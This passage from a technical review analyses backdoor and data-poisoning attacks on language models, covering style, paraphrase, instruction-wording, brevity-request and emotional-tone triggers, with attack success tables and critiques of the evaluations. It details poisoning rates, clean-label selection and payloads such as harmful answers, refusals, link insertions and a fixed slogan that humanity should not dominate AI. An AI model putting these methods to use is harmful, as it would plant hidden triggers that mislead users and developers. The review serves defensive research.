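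Qi and colleagues considered five styles and let the victim model decide between them. For each style, they trained the model to tell restyled texts from originals, then picked the style it recognised best. These are the results for BERT on SST-2:

| Style | Accuracy at recognising the style | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69% | 94.70% | 88.58% |
| Romantic poetry | 93.09% | 91.61% | 89.18% |
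| Shakespeare | 92.64% | 91.94% | 88.14% |
| Song lyrics | 92.59% | 91.49% | 88.80% |
| Tweets | 78.43% | 72.30% | 86.82% |

The tweet style probably did worst because film review snippets look a lot like tweets. As with rare sentence templates, a trigger works better when little in the clean data resembles it.

The second loss term in their training comes from a small classifier, attached to the victim model, that has to judge whether each text is poisoned:

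L = L_task + L_aux

The extra term pushes the model to represent style clearly, even where style would not help much with the task. Without it, ASR on SST-2 fell only slightly, from 94.7% to 92.2%, so an attacker who supplies just the data would be nearly as successful.

Besides SST-2, the experiments covered AG's News and a set of posts from a white supremacist forum, labelled hateful or clean. The victim models were BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT. ASR was between 90.2% and 98.0% in all nine combinations of dataset and model, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.4 points. The poisoned examples had wrong labels. Qi and colleagues tuned the poisoning rate separately for each attack and do not report the final values.

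Some of the rewrites are obviously Biblical. In one film review, "a stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord". But a sentence about a film's jabs became "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise", which has nothing Biblical about it. BERT could tell restyled reviews from originals about 95% of the time, so it probably used features that a human reader would not associate with the Bible.

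Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, developed a similar attack called LISM. They tested it on five model architectures, three security-critical tasks and three trigger styles, and report that it was effective and stealthy. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical moderation model. If its training data often labels toxic posts in very formal prose as safe, the model may learn to ignore toxicity in anything formal. The study itself was designed to use African American Vernacular English as the trigger. People who write in a dialect used this way would activate the backdoor without knowing it exists.

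### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that researchers overestimate style and syntactic trigger attacks because the backdoor is not the main reason for their high success rates.

*Mind the Style of Text!* provides some evidence that restyling a review can change its sentiment. Qi and colleagues showed people 200 restyled reviews that had changed an unpoisoned model's answer, and people judged that only 49.5% kept their original sentiment. The model may have been right to change its answer on the rest. These reviews are not a representative sample of restyled text, though, because the experiment kept only those that changed the model's answer, and a rewrite that reverses the meaning is more likely to do that.

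A later experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) also used STRAP to put SST-2 reviews into Biblical style, but poisoned only 1% of the training data and kept the labels correct. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, then gave the target label to 19% of the triggered reviews. That figure includes ordinary errors as well as the effects of lost meaning, confusion caused by the style and any backdoor the model had learned. If restyling alone misleads BERT about as often as RoBERTa, most of the 94.7% on SST-2 came from the poisoning. Shen and colleagues' claim looks too strong for this case, but their warning still applies to any study that does not test an unpoisoned model on the same rewrites.

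### A chatbot's habits as the trigger

An attacker may not need a named style if a plain sentence about a jab can carry a "Biblical" trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, had ChatGPT reword texts while keeping their sentiment and rough length. They gave the reworded texts the target label and called the method BGMAttack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, had already used differences between generated and natural text to make trigger sentences.

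BGMAttack relies on the way a language model writes. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its preferences differ slightly from those of human reviewers. One word reveals very little, but the evidence adds up over a text. Suppose M is the rewriting model and H is a typical human writer. The evidence that M wrote the words w₁ to wₙ is

Σ log [P_M(wᵢ | earlier words) / P_H(wᵢ | earlier words)]

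If each word contributes 0.1 on average (an invented figure), the odds in favour of M are about 7 to 1 for a 19-word review and more than 2 million to 1 for a 148-word review. BERT can learn words and combinations that carry the same information, although it does not calculate this sum.

BERT's results fit this account. Its ASR was 90.2% on SST-2, where reviews average 19 words, 98.2% on AG's News, and about 99.4% on three sets of longer reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB. The BiLSTM's results do not fit, because its ASR was higher on SST-2 (98.5%) than on the longer reviews (92% to 94%). The *Hidden Killer* template did badly on long texts with both models. With BERT, its ASR was 44% on Amazon reviews and 43% on Yelp reviews.

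Texts without a named style can still have a style. In one sample from the Amazon data, a buyer complained that a piece of jewellery "Turned my finger green". ChatGPT rewrote this as "my digit acquired a green hue". A classifier could learn this stiff choice of synonyms much as it learns "thereof" and "mighty".

The classifier could also learn formatting rather than style. SST-2 texts start sentences with lower-case letters and put spaces before punctuation marks. Rewriting programs tend to produce normal capitals and spacing, so the "style" might be little more than that difference. You et al. edited their rewritten texts to match the SST-2 format, and believe they were the first to do so. The grammar counts in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* suggest the same problem, with an average of 3.76 errors in original SST-2 texts and 0.21 after ChatGPT's rewriting. Formatting is a weaker explanation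 for the Amazon results, since the sample review has ordinary capitals and spacing.

BGMAttack lowered accuracy on the short reviews in SST-2. When Li and colleagues poisoned about 15% of each dataset, BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. If all the lost accuracy came from reviews outside the target class, which make up about half of the test set, the backdoor misfired on roughly one in nine of them. The backdoor was also easier to remove than one based on a rare word. Further training on clean data reduced its ASR on SST-2 to 56%, while the rare-word attack stayed at 100%. On the three sets of longer reviews, BGMAttack kept an ASR of 88% to 97%.

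### Correct labels and many voices

You et al. replaced STRAP with GPT-3.5, which can imitate a style from a short description. Their attack, LLMBkd, therefore doesn't require collecting Biblical or poetic text or training a rewriting model. They tried 14 styles, including those of a lawyer, a sports commentator and a 1940s gangster film. They also told GPT-3.5 which sentiment to express, so that the poisoned training reviews were actually positive and the triggered test reviews were actually negative. This makes rewrites less likely to change a review's sentiment by accident.

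Correct labels make the backdoor much harder to teach. Wan and colleagues' linear classifier, from the first part of the report, gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose the ordinary words of a review contribute a score s, and training changes only the trigger's weight w. To cancel the words of a plainly negative review, with s = −4, the weight has to rise from 0 to 4. Each training step on a triggered example raises w by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + e^(s + w)). The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to

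∫₀⁴ (1 + e^(s + w)) dw = 4 + e^s (e⁴ − 1)

This comes to about 5 for negative reviews falsely labelled positive (s = −4), about 58 for borderline reviews (s = 0), and about 2,930 for plainly positive reviews with correct labels (s = 4). A real model adjusts millions of weights at once, so the ratios are not predictions. But they explain why a few wrongly labelled examples can have the same effect as many correctly labelled ones, and why correctly labelled examples have more effect when their wording is ambiguous.

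You et al. used the same idea to select poisoned examples. They ran the candidate texts through a model trained on clean data and kept those with the lowest predicted probability of the target label. The table compares several attacks on SST-2, all with correct labels and a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Trigger | ASR without selection | ASR with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 19.2% | 86.1% |
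| Sentence structure | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| Biblical style, written by STRAP | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Biblical style, written by GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% |

The rare-word trigger did almost nothing here, although it reaches a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 with dirty labels and higher poisoning rates. GPT-3.5's Biblical style is the exception, perhaps because its stylistic markers are much denser. Where STRAP turned a dismissive review into "harmless diversions and little ones", GPT-3.5 began with "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion". Several strong markers in each text give the model more to learn from. The choice of style also matters, as GPT-3.5's tweet style had an ASR of only 26.1% without selection.

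GPT-3.5 also rewrote texts with no style specified, a setup close to BGMAttack with correct labels. With selection, ASR was 39.7% on SST-2 but 96.1% on AG's News. A 1% poisoning rate means about 69 texts in SST-2 and 1,080 in AG's News, and this difference may account for much of the gap in ASR.

To check the labels, five computer science students judged the sentiment of 600 texts. The GPT-3.5 rewrites had fewer label errors than the texts from STRAP or the sentence-structure attack. You et al. had first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who did barely better than chance even on the original reviews. Selecting texts that a clean model rejects may also weaken the claim that all labels are correct, because the model is most likely to reject texts labelled positive that are really negative.

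### Comparing the figures

| | Qi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter and trigger | STRAP, Biblical style | ChatGPT, no named style | GPT-3.5, Biblical style |
| Datasets | SST-2, forum hate speech, AG's News | SST-2, AG's News, Amazon, Yelp, IMDB | SST-2, AG's News, two sets of abusive or toxic text |
| Main victim models | BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT | BERT, BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
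| Labels | Dirty | Dirty | Clean |
| Poisoning rate | Tuned; final value not reported | About 15% | 1% for the figures below |
| ASR on SST-2 | 94.7% (BERT) | 90.2% (BERT) | 92.0%, or 96.7% with selection |
| ASR on other datasets | 90.2% to 98.0% | 98.2% to 99.5% (BERT) | 99.0% to 99.9% with selection |
| Clean accuracy on SST-2 (unpoisoned model in brackets) | 88.6% (91.7%) | 86.4% (91.9%) | Reported as high (93.0%) |
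| Human check on SST-2 | Annotators' F1 at spotting poisoned texts: 15.1 | Authors' reading of samples | Students checked sentiment, not naturalness |
| Average perplexity on SST-2 | 162 | 77, against 235 for the originals | 224 lower than the originals |

The three similar ASR figures for SST-2 come from very different attacks. Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 reviews with false labels, while You and colleagues needed about 69 with correct ones. STRAP's Biblical style had an ASR of 94.7% in *Mind the Style of Text!* and 19.1% in You and colleagues' comparison. The two tests differ in the labels, the victim model, the formatting and the extra loss term, and very likely in the poisoning rate. These figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

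The evidence on naturalness is weaker than the attack results. Qi and colleagues' annotators scored an F1 of 87.0 on normal texts and, as in the *Hidden Killer* test, accepted almost everything as human-written. Li and colleagues mention three "human cognition assessments" in their abstract, but later acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from automatic measures and that independent human evaluation is still necessary.

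Perplexity is a poor substitute for human judgement. You and colleagues found that adding an unrelated sentence about a 3D movie to SST-2 reviews lowered their perplexity by 146, although most readers would notice the sentence at once. They also point out that flawless sentences may reveal that a language model wrote them when the rest of the dataset is full of human mistakes, and that the most distinctive styles are the easiest to spot as outliers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) later examined subtle clean-label backdoors built from style attributes.

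### What tests on classifiers leave open

A classifier's payload is a label that it already gives to many ordinary texts, so a mistake can look like a successful attack. A model that writes free text has to produce a particular sentence or link that it would almost never produce by chance, which makes success easier to recognise. But the model has more to learn, because it has to add the payload and still answer the request properly.

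Each of these classifiers was also trained on only one kind of text. Film reviews are rarely written in a Biblical style, so that style identifies the poisoned examples almost perfectly. An instruction-tuned model may have trained on sermons, sonnets and contracts with legitimate answers, which would weaken the link between a style and the payload. In the main experiments, the same program wrote both the poisoned training texts and the triggered test texts, so the results do not show whether Biblical prose written by a person would activate the backdoor.

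Wei and colleagues raise the more practical objection that studies of backdoors in language models rarely explain how text containing the trigger would reach the model in normal use. Someone who wants to get a hateful post past a moderation model has an obvious reason to restyle it, but it is harder to see why anyone would rewrite another person's film review in a biblical style.

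## Rewritten task instructions as triggers that carry over to other tasks

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu and colleagues reword only the task instruction, not the texts, which makes it easier to see how the trigger would reach the model. Chatbot users could include the trigger because they write their own instructions, but someone who only submits posts to a moderation system could not, because the operator has already written the instruction.

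### A few dozen reworded instructions

Xu and colleagues used four classification datasets: SST-2, TREC (questions labelled by the kind of answer they call for), a set of posts labelled as hateful or not, and a set of tweets labelled by emotion. They attacked FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, as well as LLaMA2 and the older GPT-2.

Their attack is clean-label, meaning the attacker picks training examples whose correct answer is already the target label and changes only the instruction. Suppose every example in SST-2 comes with the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" The attacker takes 69 positive reviews, 1% of the training set, and gives them a different instruction.

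Xu and colleagues estimate that the attacker has to supply about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 69 examples, that is 14 or 15 tokens each, roughly one sentence.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues also published ProAttack, an attack of this family. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, list it alongside structure and style triggers as an attack that uses the prompt itself as the trigger.

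### The same rewriting in two places

The experiment is useful mainly because it applies the same kinds of rewriting to both the input and the instruction. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for FLAN-T5, averaged over the four datasets. The wordings are invented, and the ordinary instruction is again "Is this review positive or negative?"

| What the attacker changes | Illustration | Average ASR |
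|---|---|---|
| Input, in Biblical style | Verily this tale did gladden mine heart. | 17.31% |
| Input, in the *Hidden Killer* structure | When the tale ended, I was glad. | 45.87% |
| Instruction, one word replaced by a synonym | Is this critique positive or negative? | 12.40% |
| Instruction, replaced by an unrelated one | How long does it take to learn the violin? | 80.43% |
| Instruction, in an unusual structure | When you have read the review, you will name its sentiment. | 85.76% |
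| Instruction, in Biblical style | Judge thou whether this testimony be of gladness or of sorrow. | 88.09% |
| Instruction, replaced by a plausible one that a language model induced from examples | State the attitude that the writer takes. | 95.36% |

Biblical style was about five times as effective in the instruction as in the input, and the unusual sentence structure was almost twice as effective there. The one-word change was the least effective trigger in the table, and some of its 12.40% is probably ordinary error.

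Instruction tuning may explain why triggers are so effective in the instruction. The training data may pair the same film review with a request to classify, summarise or translate it. The correct output depends on the instruction, so the model learns to follow it. Training does not similarly teach the model to change its behaviour when a review is written in an old-fashioned style.

A new instruction may also increase how much the model learns from each poisoned example. In Wan and colleagues' linear classifier, a correctly labelled positive review produces a gradient of only about 0.018 on the trigger's weight when the model already assigns the right answer a probability of 98%. If an unusual instruction lowers that probability to 50%, the gradient rises to 0.5, about 28 times as large, even though the label is still correct.

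### Why one changed word is not enough

Putting a trigger in the instruction does not guarantee success, since the synonym trigger is also there and fails. A reworded instruction also has to differ enough from the ordinary one.

A simple linear model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the model represents each instruction as a vector of length 1, and let c be the cosine similarity between the ordinary instruction and the reworded one, so that c = 1 means they point in the same direction. The clean examples have the ordinary instruction with every label, so training keeps that instruction from favouring any label. The poisoned examples can then use only the part of the reworded instruction that the ordinary one lacks. For a given amount of training, their effect on the score is proportional to

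1 − c²

This comes to 0.02 if a synonym leaves c at 0.99, and to 0.75, about 38 times as much, if a full rewrite lowers c to 0.5. These similarities are invented, but they illustrate how thousands of clean examples with nearly the same instruction can cancel the effect of the attacker's few dozen. The rare sentence templates in *Hidden Killer* and the unusual styles in *Mind the Style of Text!* worked better for much the same reason.

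Distinctiveness does not explain the whole ranking. An unrelated question should be the least similar to the ordinary instruction, yet its ASR was 15 points lower than the plausible instruction's. Perhaps a model more easily learns to associate a rule with an instruction that makes sense. The wording of a plausible instruction might also favour the target label, which would raise ASR even without poisoning. Testing an unpoisoned model with the same instruction would measure that effect.

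### Larger models are no safer

Xu and colleagues tested the induced instruction on FLAN-T5 models of several sizes, varying the number of poisoned examples. They conclude that larger models are not necessarily more resistant, and they call large language models "few-shot poison learners" because so few examples were enough to poison them.

The modest conclusion that size gives no protection fits other results. Wan and colleagues' phrase trigger misled a model with 11 billion parameters as well as one with 3 billion, and in Shaib and colleagues' experiment the largest models depended on sentence patterns as much as the smallest. A stronger claim would be that vulnerability grows with size. A larger model generally needs fewer examples to learn any rule, including a harmful one, but it also starts out better at the intended task, so it has less to gain from a shortcut. Which effect is larger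 could easily depend on the dataset.

### Reusing the instruction and reusing the model

Xu and colleagues report two kinds of transfer, which they call instruction transfer and poison transfer.

In instruction transfer, the attacker reuses the text of one trigger instruction on other tasks instead of writing a new one for each dataset. Xu and colleagues applied the instruction induced for SST-2 to the other datasets. They describe its ASR as competitive with that of instructions made for each dataset, and as higher than that of every baseline attack. The earlier results make this unsurprising, because unrelated instructions already had an average ASR of 80%, and a sentence about a reviewer's attitude is close to an unrelated instruction when the input is a question from TREC.

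Poison transfer is a more serious claim, because it requires the backdoor itself to spread to other tasks. The researchers took a model poisoned on one dataset and tested it, without further training, on 15 others in six groups of tasks. They report that the attack carried over. If so, an attacker who poisons a single film review dataset could influence a model's answers to other kinds of questions, and a developer who checked the model only on film reviews would miss most of the damage.

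It is hard to define a successful attack on a new task. A task that asks whether one sentence follows from another has no "Positive" label. The closest label is "Yes", which models often choose when uncertain, and an instruction written for a different task increases their uncertainty. Suppose the correct answer to 100 questions is "No". Given the mismatched instruction, an unpoisoned model answers "Yes" to 60 and the poisoned model answers "Yes" to 75. The attack success rate (ASR) is 75%, but the backdoor accounts for only 15 of the "Yes" answers.

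Xu and colleagues mention no unpoisoned baseline for the 15 datasets, so their results do not rule out such a habit. Two comparisons would help:

- An unpoisoned model with the reworded instruction would show how often the mismatch alone produces "Yes".
- The poisoned model with an ordinary instruction, and with some other odd instruction, would show whether the "Yes" answers depend on the trigger or whether poisoning has made the model say "Yes" more often in general.

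Wan and colleagues provide independent evidence that backdoors can transfer between tasks. Their trigger phrase also worked on tasks outside the training data, although they had poisoned several datasets and not just one. Because the phrase was in the input, this result contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that input-level attacks cannot transfer in this way. A short phrase can go into almost any text, just as a reworded instruction can go in front of it.

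A backdoor that spreads to other tasks can also hurt the attacker, because strange outputs on an unrelated task can make a user suspicious. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested what happens when users adapt a backdoored pre-trained model to a task the attacker did not have in mind. Across four models and 16 text classification datasets, they found widespread side effects, which they call backdoor complications.

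### A style or a string

For each dataset and each type of rewrite, Xu and colleagues used one fixed sentence. Within a dataset, every poisoned example and every triggered test input in the "Biblical" condition had the same Biblical instruction, word for word. The averages for Biblical style and unusual structure therefore don't establish that FLAN-T5 learned to respond to Biblical or unusually structured instructions in general.

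A model could reach an ASR of 88% in this experiment by learning that sentence as a string, or just a few of its words, without representing its style. The unrelated instruction did nearly as well, and it had no special style or structure to learn. The reworded instructions are all distinctive sentences that the model saw many times, each with one answer.

The comparison between input and instruction therefore changes both where the style appears and whether the wording varies. The attacker had to rewrite each input text, so the words were different every time, while the instruction used the same words throughout. The table sorts the results by both properties. All of them come from poisoning with correct labels.

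| Place of the trigger | Same words every time | New words every time |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Inserted sentence: 19.2% (You and colleagues, SST-2 only) | Style: 17.31%; structure: 45.87% (Xu and colleagues) |
| Instruction | Four rewrites other than the synonym change: 80.43% to 95.36% (Xu and colleagues) | No result |

You et al. attacked a different model, RoBERTa, so their figure is only a rough guide. A fixed sentence in the input did poorly as a trigger with correct labels and a 1% poisoning rate, which suggests that fixed words are not sufficient by themselves. The instruction is probably a more effective place for the trigger. The experiment does not show whether a *style* of instruction can work as a trigger with so few poisoned examples, all correctly labelled.

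A small experiment could answer this question. Each of an attacker's 69 poisoned examples could have a different Biblical instruction, and the test could use unseen Biblical instructions and new instructions in modern English. A high ASR for the Biblical instructions and a low ASR for the modern ones would show that the model had learned the style. The truncation test in *Instructions as Backdoors* cannot show this, because a shortened sentence still consists of words from the original string.

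A backdoor tied to one sentence stays inactive until someone uses that sentence, but any user who happens to write in a particular style could trigger a backdoor tied to that style.

### Rewording each instruction separately

Kim and Lee provide evidence from newer models, using triggers whose wording varies. They built the backdoors mainly to test a defence. They poisoned 20% (about 10,400 examples) of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. In one version, they rewrote each poisoned instruction into the *Hidden Killer* structure. In another, GPT-4o reworded each one in no particular style, as in BGMAttack. The payload was either a rude reply or a refusal to answer. They trained Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B on the data and tested them on 218 other instructions, and GPT-4o judged whether the payload appeared.

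| Trigger | Payload | Model | ASR, unpoisoned | ASR, poisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned (unpoisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Rude reply | Llama2-7B | 0% | 96.3% | 56.9% (57.8%) |
| Structure | Rude reply | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 87.6% | 83.5% (90.4%) |
| Structure | Refusal | Llama2-7B | 33.0% | 87.2% | 48.6% (57.8%) |
| Structure | Refusal | Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 88.5% | 87.6% (90.4%) |
| Paraphrase | Rude reply | Llama2-7B | 0% | 83.5% | 42.2% (57.8%) |
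| Paraphrase | Rude reply | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60.6% | 78.0% (90.4%) |
| Paraphrase | Refusal | Llama2-7B | 0.9% | 87.0% | 16.5% (57.8%) |
| Paraphrase | Refusal | Qwen3-8B | 1.4% | 35.8% | 58.3% (90.4%) |

These models learned a pattern in how instructions were written and recognised it in new instructions. They cannot have memorised one sentence, because the poisoned instructions did not need to have any sentence in common. The clearest evidence is in the rows with rude replies, since the unpoisoned models were never rude in reply to the same rewritten instructions.

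Damage from the rewriting accounts for a good deal of the reported 87.2% refusal rate, since an unpoisoned Llama2-7B already refused a third of the restructured instructions. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, an instruction that asked for the average speed of a car became "If a car travels 120 miles in two hours, it's an average per hour." This no longer asks a question, so a model may have little choice but to say that it can't help. If the poisoned model would have refused the same third anyway, the backdoor changed its response to about 81% of the remaining instructions, which is still a strong effect.

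The paraphrase trigger seems to activate on many clean instructions. Llama2-7B's clean accuracy fell from 57.8% to 16.5% when the payload was a refusal. It fell less when the payload was a rude reply, perhaps because a rude reply can still be correct. Differences between the data sources may explain the false activations. An OpenAI model wrote the clean Alpaca instructions, GPT-4o wrote the poisoned ones, and the test instructions came from another collection. A model that learned to detect phrasing unlike Alpaca's would treat many ordinary test instructions as triggers.

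Kim and Lee's results do not fill the gap left by *Instructions as Backdoors*. Their attacker controlled about 150 times as many examples as one who poisons 1% of SST-2 (69 examples), and replaced the correct answers with rude ones or refusals. A model can learn the structure of an instruction as a trigger under those conditions, but it may need far more than 69 examples when the attacker leaves the answers correct.

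### Ordinary requests as triggers

He, Jiang and colleagues moved further from fixed wording in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (2025). Their triggers are everyday requests about the form of an answer: a limit on its length, a number of sentences or paragraphs, a reply in French, or the active voice. Many wordings can express the same request, so "Give me a brief response" and "Keep your answer under 20 tokens" should both activate the same backdoor.

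In the main version of the attack, called BrieFool, the payload is a harmful answer to a request that the model would normally refuse. Let q be such a request, Cₛ the target condition (for example, a short answer) and Cₙ any other condition. The attacker wants training to raise two probabilities:

P(harmful answer | Cₛ, q) and P(refusal | Cₙ, q)

The request is the same in both, so the model can satisfy both aims only if its output depends on the condition. He and colleagues varied the wording of the condition across the poisoned examples. They argue that different wordings of the same condition have similar representations in the model, so a rule learned from some wordings should extend to the others.

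This is dirty poisoning, because the poisoned examples have harmful answers. The clean training set contained 2,000 examples from a public collection of human feedback, so a poisoning rate of 1% is about 20 examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models accepted when the user also asked for a short answer.

| Poisoning rate | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
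| 0.5% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 57.5% | 38.1% | 59.8% |
| 3% | 85.3% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.8% |

When not asked for a short answer, the models poisoned at 5% accepted less than 4% of the harmful requests, so fine-tuning had not simply destroyed their safety training. The results table has no row for unpoisoned models asked for short answers, but the acceptance rates at 0.5% poisoning are a likely upper limit on the effect of asking for brevity alone. That limit is far below the rates at 3% poisoning and above.

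At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack also worked in the other four conditions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and most average scores were above 4.

He and colleagues compared BrieFool with two earlier attacks, whose ASR never exceeded 57.2%. The comparison favours BrieFool, because the earlier attacks were designed for fixed triggers and the test used varied wordings. But it shows that a model trained on one trigger phrase does not reliably respond to other phrases with the same meaning, which is a reason to doubt that one repeated Biblical sentence would teach a model to respond to Biblical instructions in general.

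It is unclear whether the models learned the meaning of the request or a list of common wordings, and the paper does not specify whether the test wordings were absent from the training data. Back-translation provides some evidence that they learned the meaning. The researchers translated each prompt into Chinese and back into English, which changes words but usually keeps the request. BrieFool's ASR on GPT-3.5-turbo fell only from 94.3% to 88.0%, while that of an earlier attack with a short fixed trigger fell from 53.3% to 12.4%. However, translation may leave a phrase such as "in five sentences" unchanged, so this result does not prove that the models learned the meaning.

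The precision of the trigger is also uncertain. He and colleagues measured the low acceptance rate on prompts without the target condition, and they give no separate rates for near misses, such as a request for a long answer when the trigger is a request for a short one. A model might have learned to respond to any remark about length.

In another version of the attack, the payload is poor work. The target condition made the models much worse at school mathematics problems that require step-by-step reasoning, but without it they did about as well as unpoisoned models. The condition also lowered the quality of their writing, though less sharply. The victims are ordinary users who want a short answer, and the attacker needs no access to the model after training. The weakness of such a common trigger is that a developer who tests the model with a few requests for short answers will see the payload,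 although it may look like a normal effect of brevity.

### What further training removes

Users often train a downloaded model further on their own data, which could weaken a backdoor by accident. Xu and colleagues state that further training cannot remove an instruction attack. Clean data does not contain the reworded instruction, so nothing in it directly contradicts the response the model has learned to give to that instruction. The backdoor fades only if training changes the parts of the model that carry it.

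The reported figures show that the backdoor sometimes fades after further training. In one case ASR fell from 99.31% to 78.90%, and in another from 88.49% to 73.89%. An attacker would still be satisfied with 78.90%, so it is fair to call the backdoor persistent. But "cannot cure" should mean that further training does not reliably remove the backdoor, not that it has no effect.

The table with these figures also mixes different triggers. The poisoned models began with an ASR of 100% on the hate speech posts and on TREC, which does not match the results for the induced instruction on those datasets. Backdoor persistence in the table may therefore reflect the instruction as well as the dataset.

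He and colleagues found a similar partial effect. After they trained a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 10 normal and 10 safety examples, BrieFool's ASR fell from 94.3% to 76.8%.

Kim and Lee's results vary much more by trigger. They trained each poisoned model further on 128 clean examples from Alpaca. With the structure trigger, the share of triggered instructions that got rude replies fell only from 96.3% to 94.5% for Llama2-7B and from 87.6% to 79.8% for Qwen3-8B. With the paraphrase trigger, it fell from 83.5% to 1.8% for Llama2-7B and from 60.6% to 7.3% for Qwen3-8B. Only Llama2-7B's refusals remained common, with an ASR of 50.5% afterwards.

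A sharply defined structure may survive as a trigger because ordinary instructions rarely have it, so clean examples don't contradict the rule. GPT-4o's writing habits overlap with ordinary prose, so 128 ordinary instructions with helpful answers contradict the rule directly. This overlap would also explain why Llama2-7B's clean accuracy rose from 42.2% to 55.5% during the same training, since the model had stopped treating so many normal instructions as triggers. A reworded instruction like Xu and colleagues' resembles the structure trigger because almost nobody would write that exact sentence by chance. Other defences may do more. Xu and colleagues report that training on human feedback and including clean demonstrations in the prompt might weaken the backdoor to some degree.

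## Style triggers in models that write free text

A model that writes free text has more to learn from poisoned data than a classifier, which only has to choose a label. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) compared the two tasks using the same trigger, a fixed sentence in front of the input. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89% for classification and 58% for free text, where the payload was a harmful answer. With 5% poisoned, the rates were 94% and 63%.

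Success means something different in each task, so the gap is only a rough measure of difficulty. The gap also depends on the payload. Roughly, style triggers have been most reliable when the model learns to replace its answer with one fixed sentence, less reliable when it learns to add a short text after a normal answer, and least reliable when it learns to give harmful answers that have no wording in common.

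### A fixed sentence in place of the answer

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotional tone as the trigger in an attack they call Paraesthesia. They sorted emotions by pleasantness and energy into four broad tones: hostile, cold, excited and humble. A language model rewrote instructions in one of these tones without changing the task. For example, "Correct this sentence" might become "Correct this sentence NOW, I am sick of waiting!!!" The payload was a fixed sentence declaring that humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence.

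The attacker supplies data but does not control training. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set, or 364 instructions, for Alpaca. They also poisoned 810 examples for AG's News and 55 for TREC, which are both classification tasks. The table shows ASR for the emotional trigger on all three datasets and for two other triggers on Alpaca.

| Model | AG's News, emotion | TREC, emotion | Alpaca, emotion | Alpaca, *Hidden Killer* structure | Alpaca, inserted rare token |
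|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 99.55% | 98.75% | 1.00% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.95% | 100% | 99.30% | 98.05% | 0.05% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 99.75% | 96.75% | 0.05% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.25% | 100% | 99.60% | 98.55% | 0.00% |

Three other models with 8 or 9 billion parameters had an ASR between 98.75% and 99.50% on Alpaca. The poisoning did little damage to ordinary performance, except that Mistral's clean accuracy on AG's News fell from 95.3% to 90.2%.

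This attack was almost as effective on free text as on labels, probably because its payload works much like a label. The triggered outputs were nearly identical to the fixed sentence, so the models had mostly stopped answering the request. A model that gives every angry message the same reply has to recognise the anger, but it doesn't have to combine the payload with a useful answer.

It is harder to explain why the rare token failed, because the same token had an ASR of 88% to 98% on AG's News with three of the four models, and other researchers have used rare tokens successfully in free text. This comparison is therefore only weak evidence that models learn emotional tone more easily than words.

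Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to emotion or to traces of machine rewriting. For each of the four tones, they had a model rewrite 200 emotional instructions in a neutral tone without changing their meaning. ASR fell from 93–99% to 0%. The neutral versions were also machine-rewritten, so machine rewriting alone does not activate the backdoor. The earlier experiments with Biblical style did not separate the effects of style and machine rewriting in this way.

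Another test looked at capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji. Removing these from the emotional instructions left ASR at 93.1%, averaged over the four models. Adding them to neutral instructions produced the payload 45.3% of the time, and emoji alone produced it 31.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that these features are neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger the backdoor. The results support the claim that they aren't necessary, but 45.3% is a large effect for features that are supposed to be by-products, and a user who types in capitals with plenty of emoji would often get the payload.

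Emotional tone is a risky trigger for the attacker because people who write angrily to chatbots could activate the backdoor by accident. The experiments used emotional instructions written by a language model, so they do not show how often real complaints would do this.

The backdoor largely survived four more passes of training on clean Alpaca examples, with ASR still at 94.1% for Llama 2 and 90.4% for Vicuna. ASR for the sentence-structure trigger fell slightly further, to 85.5% and 87.3%.

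### A short addition to a normal answer

Wei and colleagues developed BadStyle, an attack in which the model answers properly and then adds a sentence that sends the reader to a website. A model that stopped answering questions would be easier to notice. They tested six styles as triggers: Biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal, and a "structure" style that presents a request in logical steps.

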